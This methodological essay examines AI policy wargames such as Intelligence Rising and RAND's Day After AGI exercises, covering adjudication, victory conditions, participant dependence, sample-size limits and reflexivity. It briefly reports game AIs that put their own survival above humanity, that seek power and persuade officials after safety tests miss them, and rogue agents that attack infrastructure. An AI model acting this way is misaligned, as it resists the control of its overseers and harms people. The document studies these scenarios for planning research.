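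A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on which others. It has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Basic research in a lane unlocks products and capabilities. At the first language level, for example, a paper on a general language model adds a point of talent, a text-completion product adds a point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Some applications also create "concerns", harms that players can reduce by using further actions. The fourth level contains two kinds of radically transformative AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a system that pursues goals, and comprehensive AI services, a collection of more specialised systems.

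The facilitator tracks each team's hard power (military), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, along with global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success.

Some events need extra checks. Every second turn, a roll that accounts for conditions such as unemployment decides the American presidential election. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass a test representing opposition in Congress or win a soft-power contest representing the company's lawsuits. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it is complying. Cheating is harder if the parties have put effort into verification.

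A team wins by safely developing either kind of radically transformative AI. It also wins if one of its powers, or its budget, stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if someone develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures.

A final roll usually decides whether the system is safe, and players' earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams deploy systems in the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad outcome for everyone. If three systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

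### Day After AGI

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises are shorter and much simpler. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the sessions it reports, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. Participants represented their departments' interests but did not have to imitate any real office-holder. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is as it is today.

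The exercise has two turns, both written in advance. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the first turn opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. An expert briefs the group and answers questions. The participants discuss their objectives and the options their fictional staff have prepared, then agree on advice for the president. The second turn takes place a week later, when investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading worldwide. The group revises its advice, and the facilitator asks what it now thinks of its first response. Some sessions also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on and which capabilities and plans participants wished they had.

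The players' choices decide less here than in *Intelligence Rising*. They determine the advice, but the second briefing is the same whatever the group recommended in the first turn. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' terms this is close to a "decision game", in which players respond to a prompt without an adjudicator. The fixed script lets RAND put the same crisis to different groups. RAND reports four runs of Robot Insurgency, with small changes between them. Its *Infinite Potential* report covers six runs of a second scenario, Two Moonshots, which begins with a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. The disadvantage of a fixed script is that nobody finds out whether the advice would have worked. A group might order every delivery robot in the country to shut down in the first turn and still hear in the second that the agents are spreading.

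RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes another turn-based exercise. Its second turn introduces a highly capable open-weight model, much like the ministry's scenario with public weights.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The project's role-play explores how such a rapid takeoff might end. In the version that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, play begins in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A turn takes about 30 minutes and represents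 one to three months, so six turns cover six to 18 months.

The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides the outcome of contested actions, rolling dice only when unsure of the result. AI capabilities advance at a pace taken from the forecast, but in *Intelligence Rising* they depend largely on where the teams assign their researchers.

The most unusual role is the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing it in a group of about a dozen. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which made it not malicious but willing to put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. Over the rounds, it became more capable, including at training stronger systems.

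Adler concedes that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, so if a person playing the AI fails to take over, that is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail. If the person succeeds, it shows that a human can think of the plan, but the facilitator still decided whether it would work. The other two formats avoid this problem by having nobody play the AI. In *Intelligence Rising* a dice roll decides whether the final system is safe, and in Robot Insurgency the AI's behaviour is scripted. However, neither format has an AI opponent that reacts to what the humans do. Organisers who include an AI role should define it on the card, because at the test of *The Endgame* players weren't sure whether the AI team was an autonomous superintelligence or people misusing powerful models.

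| | *Intelligence Rising* | Day After AGI | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of session | About 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| Game time per turn | 2 years | Second turn a week after the first | 1 to 3 months |
| Where the AI's behaviour comes from | Technology tree and a safety roll | The script | A player, with values set by dice |
| What players' choices change | Research, power, treaties and the ending | The advice to the president | Events, but not the forecast pace of AI progress |

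### One turn, two rulings

A single made-up turn shows how much depends on adjudication. It follows the style of *Intelligence Rising*. Each point of talent or power that a team commits gives it one die, and a 5 or 6 is a success. Global stability stands at 6. After negotiating, the teams hand in these orders:

| Team | Public action | Secret action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Propose that both states inspect each other's largest training sites | Prepare sanctions on China in case the talks fail | 1 die on safety |
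| China | Accept the talks | Steal Alphabet's latest research, with 3 cyber dice | 1 die on safety |
| Alphabet | Open a research centre in Europe | Tighten security around its research | 3 dice on the next language level, 2 on safety |
| Tencent | Offer university scholarships | Prepare a team to use anything China obtains | 3 dice on a new product |

The facilitator starts with research. Alphabet's three dice show 1, 5 and 6, so it reaches the next language level. All the safety dice fail, and so does Tencent's product. The research centre and the scholarships will bring in staff next turn. The talks need no roll, since both governments say they want them.

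That leaves the theft. China's three dice show 2, 4 and 5, which is one success. The facilitator now has to decide whether one is enough, given that Alphabet spent an action on security. Suppose the facilitator thinks a company can't do much in two years to keep out a determined state. One success is then enough, which gave China a chance of

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70 per cent.

Another facilitator might think that Alphabet's precautions should count for more and require two successes. The chance of getting at least two from three dice is

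3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 26 per cent.

Both rulings are defensible, but with the same orders and the same dice they lead to different worlds.

| | One success is enough | Two successes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| The theft | Succeeds, and nobody notices | Fails, and Alphabet traces it |
| Who has the new research | Alphabet and, through China, Tencent | Alphabet alone |
| Global stability | 6 | 5 |
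| What the American team knows | Talks are going well | China was stealing while it negotiated |

In the first world, the next turn begins with friendly talks about inspections. Tencent puts all its researchers on the next level, and Alphabet, thinking it is ahead, may decide it can devote a turn to safety. In the second, the American team has sanctions ready and a reason to use them, and China may conclude that it can't catch up by research or theft and consider moving against Taiwan. An observer might conclude from the first game that secret espionage undermines agreements, or from the second that good security provokes confrontation, but either conclusion would partly reflect the facilitator's view of corporate security.

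The note-taker should record each roll, the number required and the reason for that number. If participants dispute the ruling afterwards, they can return to that turn and spend ten minutes discussing what would have happened if the ruling had gone the other way.

### Who decides what happens

The worked turn mixed dice with judgement, as most games do. The main methods of adjudication differ in speed, realism and repeatability.

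| Method | Speed | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Fast once players know them | Limited to what the designers foresaw | High |
| Argued claims | Slow | Good if the players know the subject | Low, since other players would argue differently |
| Dice | Fast | Only as good as the odds | The odds can be repeated, but a single result may not be |
| Facilitator's judgement | Usually fast | Depends on what the facilitator knows | Low, unless the reasons are on record |

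Fixed rules are best for routine matters, such as how much money a new product brings in. CSER says that moving from free-form play to codified rules made sessions more consistent, opened the game to a wider range of participants and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. But rules don't cover actions their author never considered, and people often run role-plays to see such actions.

Deciding outcomes by argument works better for unexpected moves. In a common form of the *matrix game*, a player states an action, the intended result and reasons why it should work. The other players give reasons why it shouldn't, and an umpire weighs them all and sets the odds. For instance, the ministry's lawyer could point out that the inspectorate has no right to enter a rented data centre. But at five minutes per action, four teams taking two actions each need 40 minutes, which is longer than a half-hour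 round. Confident speakers may also win more often than they should.

When dice decide whether an action succeeds, the facilitator still has to judge the odds, but stating them as a number lets others challenge that judgement. Dice also keep players from assuming that a sensible plan will work. However, players can't conclude much about inspectorates from a single roll in which the ministry's inspectorate fails despite a 70 per cent chance of success.

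A facilitator who decides outcomes by judgment alone can respond to almost anything the players do, but the outcomes then depend on one person's view of how the world works. *The Endgame* relied most heavily on this kind of judgment. It had no explicit resources, so a team could declare that it was building chip factories or attacking another country, and the game master's discretion was the main limit. The designer who watched the test complained that players couldn't tell what the game master would allow. Military gamers sometimes give these decisions to a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate. This helps when players might suspect the facilitator of steering the story.

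Contrary Research uses an AI game master instead of a human facilitator. Five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round, and the program processes them together and narrates the result. It can read all the actions at once, which a tired facilitator can't. Its assumptions about the world are no easier to inspect than a person's, but organisers could run the same actions through it 20 times and see how often the result changes.

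For the ministry, fixed rules could cover budgets and staffing, and dice could settle questions such as whether a theft succeeds. The two or three actions that directly test the inspectorate are worth the time it takes to settle them by argument.

### Results that the rules build in

Even perfectly consistent adjudication can produce a result that the designers put there themselves. Victory conditions are the easiest place to see this. Suppose a company in a game could deploy transformative AI this turn, with a 40 per cent chance that it is safe, or wait a turn for more safety research and raise the chance to 80 per cent. If it deploys now, it gets there first. If it waits, there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival deploys this turn with the same 40 per cent chance of safety, and otherwise the company deploys next turn. The first deployment ends the game. A team that scores 1 for winning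 and 0 for everything else has these expected scores:

Deploy now: 0.4

Wait: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

The team should deploy. Now change one rule, so that every team scores 1 if the first system is safe, whoever built it:

Deploy now: 0.4

Wait: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5

Now the team should wait. The technology, the rival and the danger are the same in both cases, and only the scoring has changed.

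*Intelligence Rising* is closer to the first rule. A player may well prefer a rival's safe system to a catastrophe, but that outcome doesn't count as a victory in the briefing. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, no team chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This may show either how people behave in a race or how they behave under these victory conditions. Playing some games with the second rule would help to separate the two. The other route to victory has a similar effect. States in the game often try to build military, cyber or soft power, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues note are ways to win.

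Removing victory conditions doesn't fully solve the problem. The designer who saw *The Endgame* thought a game without them would feel more scientific but less satisfying, and players who don't care how it ends may stop trying. The designer suggested instead giving each faction specific goals and having everyone else lose if the AI achieves its goals. But then whoever writes the goals decides how much they conflict.

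Other assumptions are harder to notice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. They report as a main insight that governments are always catching up. The games provide some evidence that players in government roles seldom escape this situation, but the situation comes from the design. The limit on policy actions may make it worse. Two actions in two years is very little for a government, while a company can advance its technology through its research allocation without using either of its two actions.

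The pace of AI progress is also an input. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* made it faster than their own median estimates, partly so that participants would consider faster progress than they expected and partly so that world politics would still be recognisable at the end. They later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate. The AI Futures exercise takes its pace from a forecast. Participants in either may leave more worried about rapid progress, but the game gives them no new evidence that it will happen. The AI's values are an input too, so the game gives no new evidence about those either. If four faces of a six-sided die stood for misaligned values, the AI would start out misaligned in two games out of three, before anyone had made a decision.

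A script can do the same thing without any scoring. Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn, and Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted better ways to identify attackers. The script made that finding almost inevitable. Participants also thought the right responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible, which is more informative because the group had to work that out from its own knowledge.

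The ministry can look for such effects before the session by asking what result each rule makes likely. If an inspection in its game succeeds on a roll of 3 or more, inspections will succeed two times in three, and the minister will learn only what the person who wrote that rule believed. The ministry would do better to leave the number blank, have the people playing the companies explain how they would obstruct the inspectors, and then set the odds.

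## How outcomes change with the people who play

If the ministry ran its stolen-weights game twice with the same rules and opening but different players, it could easily get two different endings. *Participant dependence* is how much an exercise's outcome depends on who takes part. A planner can't estimate it from one game. The inspectorate may have failed because the plan was weak, or because the person playing the developer happened to be a good liar. Distinguishing these explanations takes repeated runs, and several organisers have repeated an AI exercise often enough to show which results recur.

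### Who played *Intelligence Rising*

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. These groups were seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three listed as "other". The list has no category for governments.

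In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, and at most four games had no such player. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the moves more realistic. It also means that most groups had probably heard about races to advanced AI beforehand, so some of the many groups that produced a race may have been acting out what they had heard.

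The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but only 17 games have one. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated, gave each of the three facilitators their own forms to reread. Each facilitator listed recurring patterns alone, and then the three sorted the lists together. The findings for most games therefore depend on what a facilitator remembered, sometimes years later, and the paper gives rough frequencies instead of counts.

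| How often | What happened |
|---|---|
| Almost every game | At least one team championed AI safety |
| Most games | Teams schemed in secret while condemning others' bad behaviour in public; companies' progress outran the governments' ability to plan for it |
| "Quite a few" | The side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing |
| "A large minority" | The two states raced each other directly, often after nationalising companies |
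| About a third of the most recent games | China moved against Taiwan mainly because of its chip factories |
| A few | The United States and China agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly; someone used nuclear weapons |

In a typical game, the companies raced and each drew closer to its own government. The Chinese government and its company often acted as a single team without being told to, while American companies wanted favours in return for cooperating and more often deceived their government. By the fourth turn, global stability had usually fallen from 7 to 2 or 3. Near the end, the two blocs often negotiated, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. When they did sign a hurried agreement, someone often broke it, and the last minutes turned into a cyber or military conflict.

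### What varied

Players with a technical background concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about institutions and markets. Groups that played before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 were especially likely to spend the first turns on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later groups arrived knowing more about AI risk and spent more of the game on races and coordination. Players in the same room had more inventive ideas than players on video calls.

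Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many felt more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. When an election replaced a Democrat with a Republican, the next turn depended heavily on how the players chose to portray the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such changes usually damaged trust between states and tended to end badly.

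In these games, China also acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. This is weak evidence about the real China. Only the American team faced election rolls, so the rules themselves made China steadier. The rest of the result reflects how the players, who were mostly Western, imagine the Chinese government.

### What came before the good endings

Good endings almost always involved coordination between states that had strong reasons to compete. Teams had the best prospects when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed a treaty with serious verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to see it as critical that the states promise to leave each other's system of government alone, whichever of them developed transformative AI first. Without that promise, the state that was behind could see its rival's success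 as a threat to its existence and attack, even if the rival had done excellent safety work.

Pausing before anyone reached radically transformative AI also helped, though the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Some groups paused while the finished system was still some way off, but no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns once the system was ready to launch. If that pattern holds outside the game, a promise to pause is more useful when the parties make it early.

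The evidence that coordination improves outcomes is weaker than it looks, because only a few games had an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and a dice roll typically settled the ending even when nobody cheated on it. If four groups coordinated and each had an even chance of a good ending regardless, all four would still end well one time in 16. The rules also give safety research a bonus on the final roll, so good endings among groups that coordinated on it partly reflect that bonus.

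Almost every game had a safety advocate, including games that ended in disaster, so having one can't explain why some games went well. An advocate's timing or influence might explain it, but the paper doesn't compare games on either.

### Three facilitators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game's three facilitators pushed stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. The facilitators also helped to design the game, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They handled some events differently, such as an attempt to nationalise a company or the final safety check, which makes their games harder to compare. They shared lessons throughout, so their reports of the same pattern are not independent.

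The effect of the players is also hard to separate from the effect of the facilitators. According to the list of games in the paper's appendix, Ross Gruetzemacher ran seven of the eight games whose location is listed as "Remote", each time alone, and James Fox helped run all seven games for university courses. If the university games had ended worse than the others, it would be unclear whether the students or the facilitator was responsible.

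### One attack, four groups

RAND's exercises are better suited to comparing groups because the script stays nearly the same between runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
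| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

All four groups argued about who was behind the cyberattack and worried that more attacks would follow. They all wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Once they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to strike back and thought the United States would need China's help. Their ideas for striking back ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

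In the first turn, before anyone knew the culprit, the preferred response depended on whom participants blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Where that leaves China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | An enemy to deter |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A wanted member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | An urgent partner |

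The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. But participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Much depends on one early guess, so a planner would want to know who tends to guess what. Smith and colleagues mostly pool the four runs, so this can't be learned from their report. The third group had 11 analysts and one member of government staff, and the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials. If the officials suspected China and the analysts suspected an AI, that would be among the most useful results of the series. RAND's notetakers may well have recorded this. The report does mention a few differences between groups. Two discussed how to talk to the public, and they disagreed about whether civilians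 should help by destroying dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks the government needed to coordinate its response.

### Same briefing, different fears

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's second scenario. Participants first learned of China's crash programme to build AGI. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for government support. Everyone knew who the actors were, but participants still disagreed, this time because they feared different things. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding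 with China.

Disagreements about what counts as transformative AI also led participants to disagree about how fast the president should act. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first believed they had little time and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, RAND, April 2026) reports a larger set of ten exercises, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better disease surveillance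 and early warning, which is useful whichever of these views one takes.

In all three scenarios, people with the same briefing reached different recommendations because they started from different judgements about the danger. This is good evidence that outcomes depend on who plays, but it doesn't show how much, because the published findings sort opinions by those judgements and seldom by playing group. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, and Girven, a co-author of the virus report, describes the series as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. The series could become such a body of evidence if RAND published what each group recommended and who was in it.

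### A competent, worried China

First-hand accounts of the AI Futures exercise describe individual games in more detail. In one, the organisers made the American government more competent and more worried about AI than they expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

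Someone who played in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more allies, and could have kept racing if nobody accepted its terms, so China was glad to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. In the other game, where China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't fear losing control of AI. Another person involved thought China could have pushed much harder for an early deal, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

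The explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it, because the roles changed and the AI's goals were also drawn at random. In the game with the worried China, the draw produced an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour. The AI then got its way largely by persuasion, since everyone important relied on AI advisers. If the draw had produced a harmless AI, China's weak bargaining position might not have mattered. Dice also set the values of Adler's AI character, so a different roll could have had Adler trying to help humanity in a game with the same dozen people.

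A version for a very different audience, however, suggests that some results stay the same when the players change. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adaptation of the exercise in Warsaw, with roles that included meat producers, campaigners and donors. Much of what happened in the game could only have come from that group. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike, and a donor tried to assassinate the American president. Yet the game ended close to war between the United States and China, as an earlier run with an animal welfare scenario had. Players evidently don't need expertise in AI to reach that ending. The roles and the opening may push any group towards it, or people may already expect it.

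### Separating the causes

Outcomes in these games vary with at least four factors: the players, the roles they receive, the facilitator who rules on their actions, and the dice rolls. A single event can involve several of these. In an *Intelligence Rising* election, a dice roll determines the president, which changes the role, and the players then decide what such a president would do.

The way to isolate one cause is to change it and keep the others still.

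| To measure the effect of | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Players | The group | Opening, role cards and facilitator |
| Roles | Who plays whom, or what one card says | Group, opening and facilitator |
| Facilitator | Who rules on the orders | The written orders and the dice |
| Chance | The dice | The written orders and the odds |

Two checks take little effort after a game. A ministry can give the written orders from the decisive turn to a second facilitator who hasn't heard how the first one ruled, and it can reroll the dice for that turn several times. These checks cover only one turn, because players would have responded differently to a different result, but they show whether the turning point was a matter of luck.

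Measuring how the players affect the outcome takes more people. Suppose the ministry invites four groups and has each play two openings, one in which the developer reports the theft of its model weights and one in which a newspaper reveals the theft. The ministry then records how many weeks pass in each game before inspectors enter the laboratory.

| | Developer reports the theft | Newspaper reveals it | Average |
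|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Group 4 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

Each row shows one group playing from different openings, and each column shows different groups playing from the same opening. Every group takes longer when the newspaper breaks the story, by three weeks on average. The differences between groups are larger, with averages ranging from three weeks to ten. In this example, the ministry learns more about its inspectorate by asking what groups 1 and 2 did differently than by writing a third opening.

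People learn from their first game, so half the groups must play the openings in the opposite order. The ministry must also spread its facilitators across the groups. If one facilitator ran groups 1 and 2 and another ran groups 3 and 4, the gap between four weeks and ten might come entirely from one facilitator being hard on inspectors. Even then, each figure comes from a single game and depends partly on luck, so a difference of a week or two between groups means little.

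### What 4 games or 43 can rule out

When something never happens in a series of games, it is tempting to conclude that it can't. Suppose an outcome has probability p in each game. If the games are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n games is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with never seeing it, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

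If an outcome does not appear in any of four games, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53. An outcome that would occur in 53 per cent of all such games still has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the four.

| Independent games | An outcome never seen could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 4 (Robot Insurgency) | 53% |
| 6 (Two Moonshots) | 39% |
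| 10 (Viral Uplift) | 26% |
| 17 (*Intelligence Rising* games with a form) | 16% |
| 43 (all the *Intelligence Rising* games) | 7% |

To bring the bound down to 5 per cent, organisers need 59 games.

The same reasoning applies to unanimous results. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought the United States would need China's help against a rogue AI, but the true share of such groups that would agree could be as low as 47 per cent. A small series of exercises can also miss good ideas. The possibility that the phone network might be compromised came up in RAND's exercise, but if only a quarter of all groups would notice it, four groups would all overlook it about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴).

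No team in the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* postponed a launch over imminent safety concerns. If the games were independent, this would suggest that such a delay happens in at most about 7 per cent of games like these. They weren't independent, because three people ran them all, shared lessons between games, and found players largely by word of mouth. A facilitator who always presents the choice to delay in the same discouraging tone will get similar answers from very different groups.

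A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If each facilitator runs m games, and ρ measures how alike one facilitator's games are (0 if they are no more alike than anyone else's, 1 if they always end the same way), then n games are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ignoring the ten games that had more than one facilitator, m is about 14.

| ρ | Equivalent independent games | Upper bound for an outcome never seen |
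|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Even slight similarity doubles the bound. The paper doesn't report results for individual games, so readers can't estimate ρ, and the facilitators' exchanges with one another would weaken the evidence further. RAND's series has a similar weakness, because RAND invited people partly on the recommendation of other invitees and its own experts, and many players were RAND analysts.

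Overlapping networks also cause a problem that no correction can fix. All these bounds apply only to games whose players and rules are similar to those already studied. If nearly all the players have read the same essays about AI races, a thousand more such games would only measure more precisely how readers of those essays behave. A cabinet that has never heard of the essays might behave quite differently, and the only way to find out is to run games with people like its members.

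### Language models as players

A language model can play every role in a thousand games overnight, but the larger sample helps with only one of the four causes. The games show how much the result varies with the dice and with the randomness in the model's own answers. They show little about how much it would vary with other players, because the same model plays every game. In the formula, m is therefore 1,000. If ρ is 0.5, the thousand games are equivalent to about two independent games, and running more can never raise that number above 1/ρ. Giving the model different roles doesn't solve this, for the same reason that the simulated panel on German energy couldn't replace real stakeholders.

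Organisers can test whether a model is an adequate stand-in for human experts by giving both the same briefing and choices, then having someone judge the moves without knowing who made them. The comparison should cover the whole spread of choices as well as the most common one. If six out of ten groups of officials blame China for the cyberattack and four blame an AI, a model that always blames China matches the majority but misses the disagreement that the planner needs to see.

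Robot Insurgency offers a ready-made test in two steps. The first is to tell the model who carried out the attack and see whether its advice changes as the participants' did. A model could pass this step by knowing how governments usually respond to enemies and allies. The second step, which is much harder to pass, is to withhold the attacker's identity and compare the model's guesses with those of real groups. This requires group-by-group results, which RAND hasn't published. Organisers would also have to repeat the test whenever they changed models, because results from a 2024 model can't be assumed to hold for one released in 2026.

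## When participants can bring about the futures they describe

Unlike a student playing the role, the real head of an AI company can leave a scenario exercise and start an actual AI race. Planners want real decision-makers at their exercises for their knowledge of what a developer or a government could do. But their presence undermines assumptions that scenario planning inherited from the oil industry. Organisers have to deal with *reflexivity*, the effect that describing a future has on whether it happens.

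### What scenario planners usually assume

Shell had no control over whether oil producers would cut supply, and writing about a shortage did not cause one. Classical scenario planning suits a planner in this position. It assumes that scenarios describe conditions outside the planner's control, that describing those conditions doesn't change them, and that the people judging what is plausible have no stake in the answer.

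Ramirez, Lang and colleagues still teach the method this way in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. They describe how Fazer, a Finnish food company, began by asking what it would do if its sales or margins collapsed. Those questions focused too much on Fazer itself, so its planners asked instead what might happen to the markets and crops it depends on. In one of the resulting scenarios, countermeasures against climate change fail.

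| Assumption | At a food company | With AI developers and officials in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions lie outside the planner's control | Fazer can't choose next decade's weather | A developer chooses when to start a training run, and a government chooses whether to sign a treaty |
| Describing them doesn't alter them | Crops grow no differently after a workshop | A rival who hears that a race is coming may start preparing for one |
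| Those judging plausibility have no stake | Managers gain little by misjudging a harvest | A developer that persuades a ministry that limits are unworkable may escape them |

Fazer's managers also had a stake, since they had approved the strategy under examination. The exercise was meant to challenge that strategy's "ghost scenario", which is what Ramirez and colleagues call the unspoken future that a strategy takes for granted. Loyalty to the strategy could lead a manager to misjudge the harvest, but that misjudgment wouldn't change the harvest itself.

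No single participant can control an AI race. A company that holds back may fall behind, so each company's leader can honestly describe the race as an outside force. Avin describes AI futures as "of our own making, by action or inaction", which is true of the leaders as a group even when each feels powerless.

### Predictions that change their subject

The best-known account of the problem, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue up to withdraw their money, and by the next day it has failed. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. Another of his examples resembles an AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and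 the growing stockpiles help to bring the war about.

Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote. In a "suicidal prophecy", people respond to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true. He also warned that a prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right. So if a race does break out, that alone won't show that the people who described it beforehand understood the world correctly.

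Merton's definition leaves out a case that matters for AI. If companies are already racing, a scenario about a race is accurate from the start, but it may still make them go faster. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck offered a broader test. Roughly, a prediction is reflexive if the outcome would have been different had the prediction spread differently, because people believed it and acted on it. By this test, the same scenario can be reflexive if a minister believes it and acts on it, but not if nobody reads it.

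The economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change what it forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered him in 1954. Let p be the published probability of an event and f(p) the probability that results once people have read it. The published figure is correct if

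f(p) = p

Such a figure always exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Since f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and a prediction of that p remains true after publication.

### Three ways governments might react

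Suppose a ministry publishes a probability that host states will race each other within eight years. Whether they do could depend heavily on how readers react to the forecast.

| Published probability | Fear spreads: f = 0.2 + 0.6p | Alarm works: f = 0.9 − 0.8p | Governments act only from 0.5 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
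| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

When fear spreads, governments that expect a race prepare for one. If publishing a figure p produces a result of 0.2 + 0.6p, the only correct figure is 0.5. If the ministry first publishes 0.2 and keeps revising its figure to match the result, it publishes 0.32, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.46, and comes within one percentage point of 0.5 after seven revisions.

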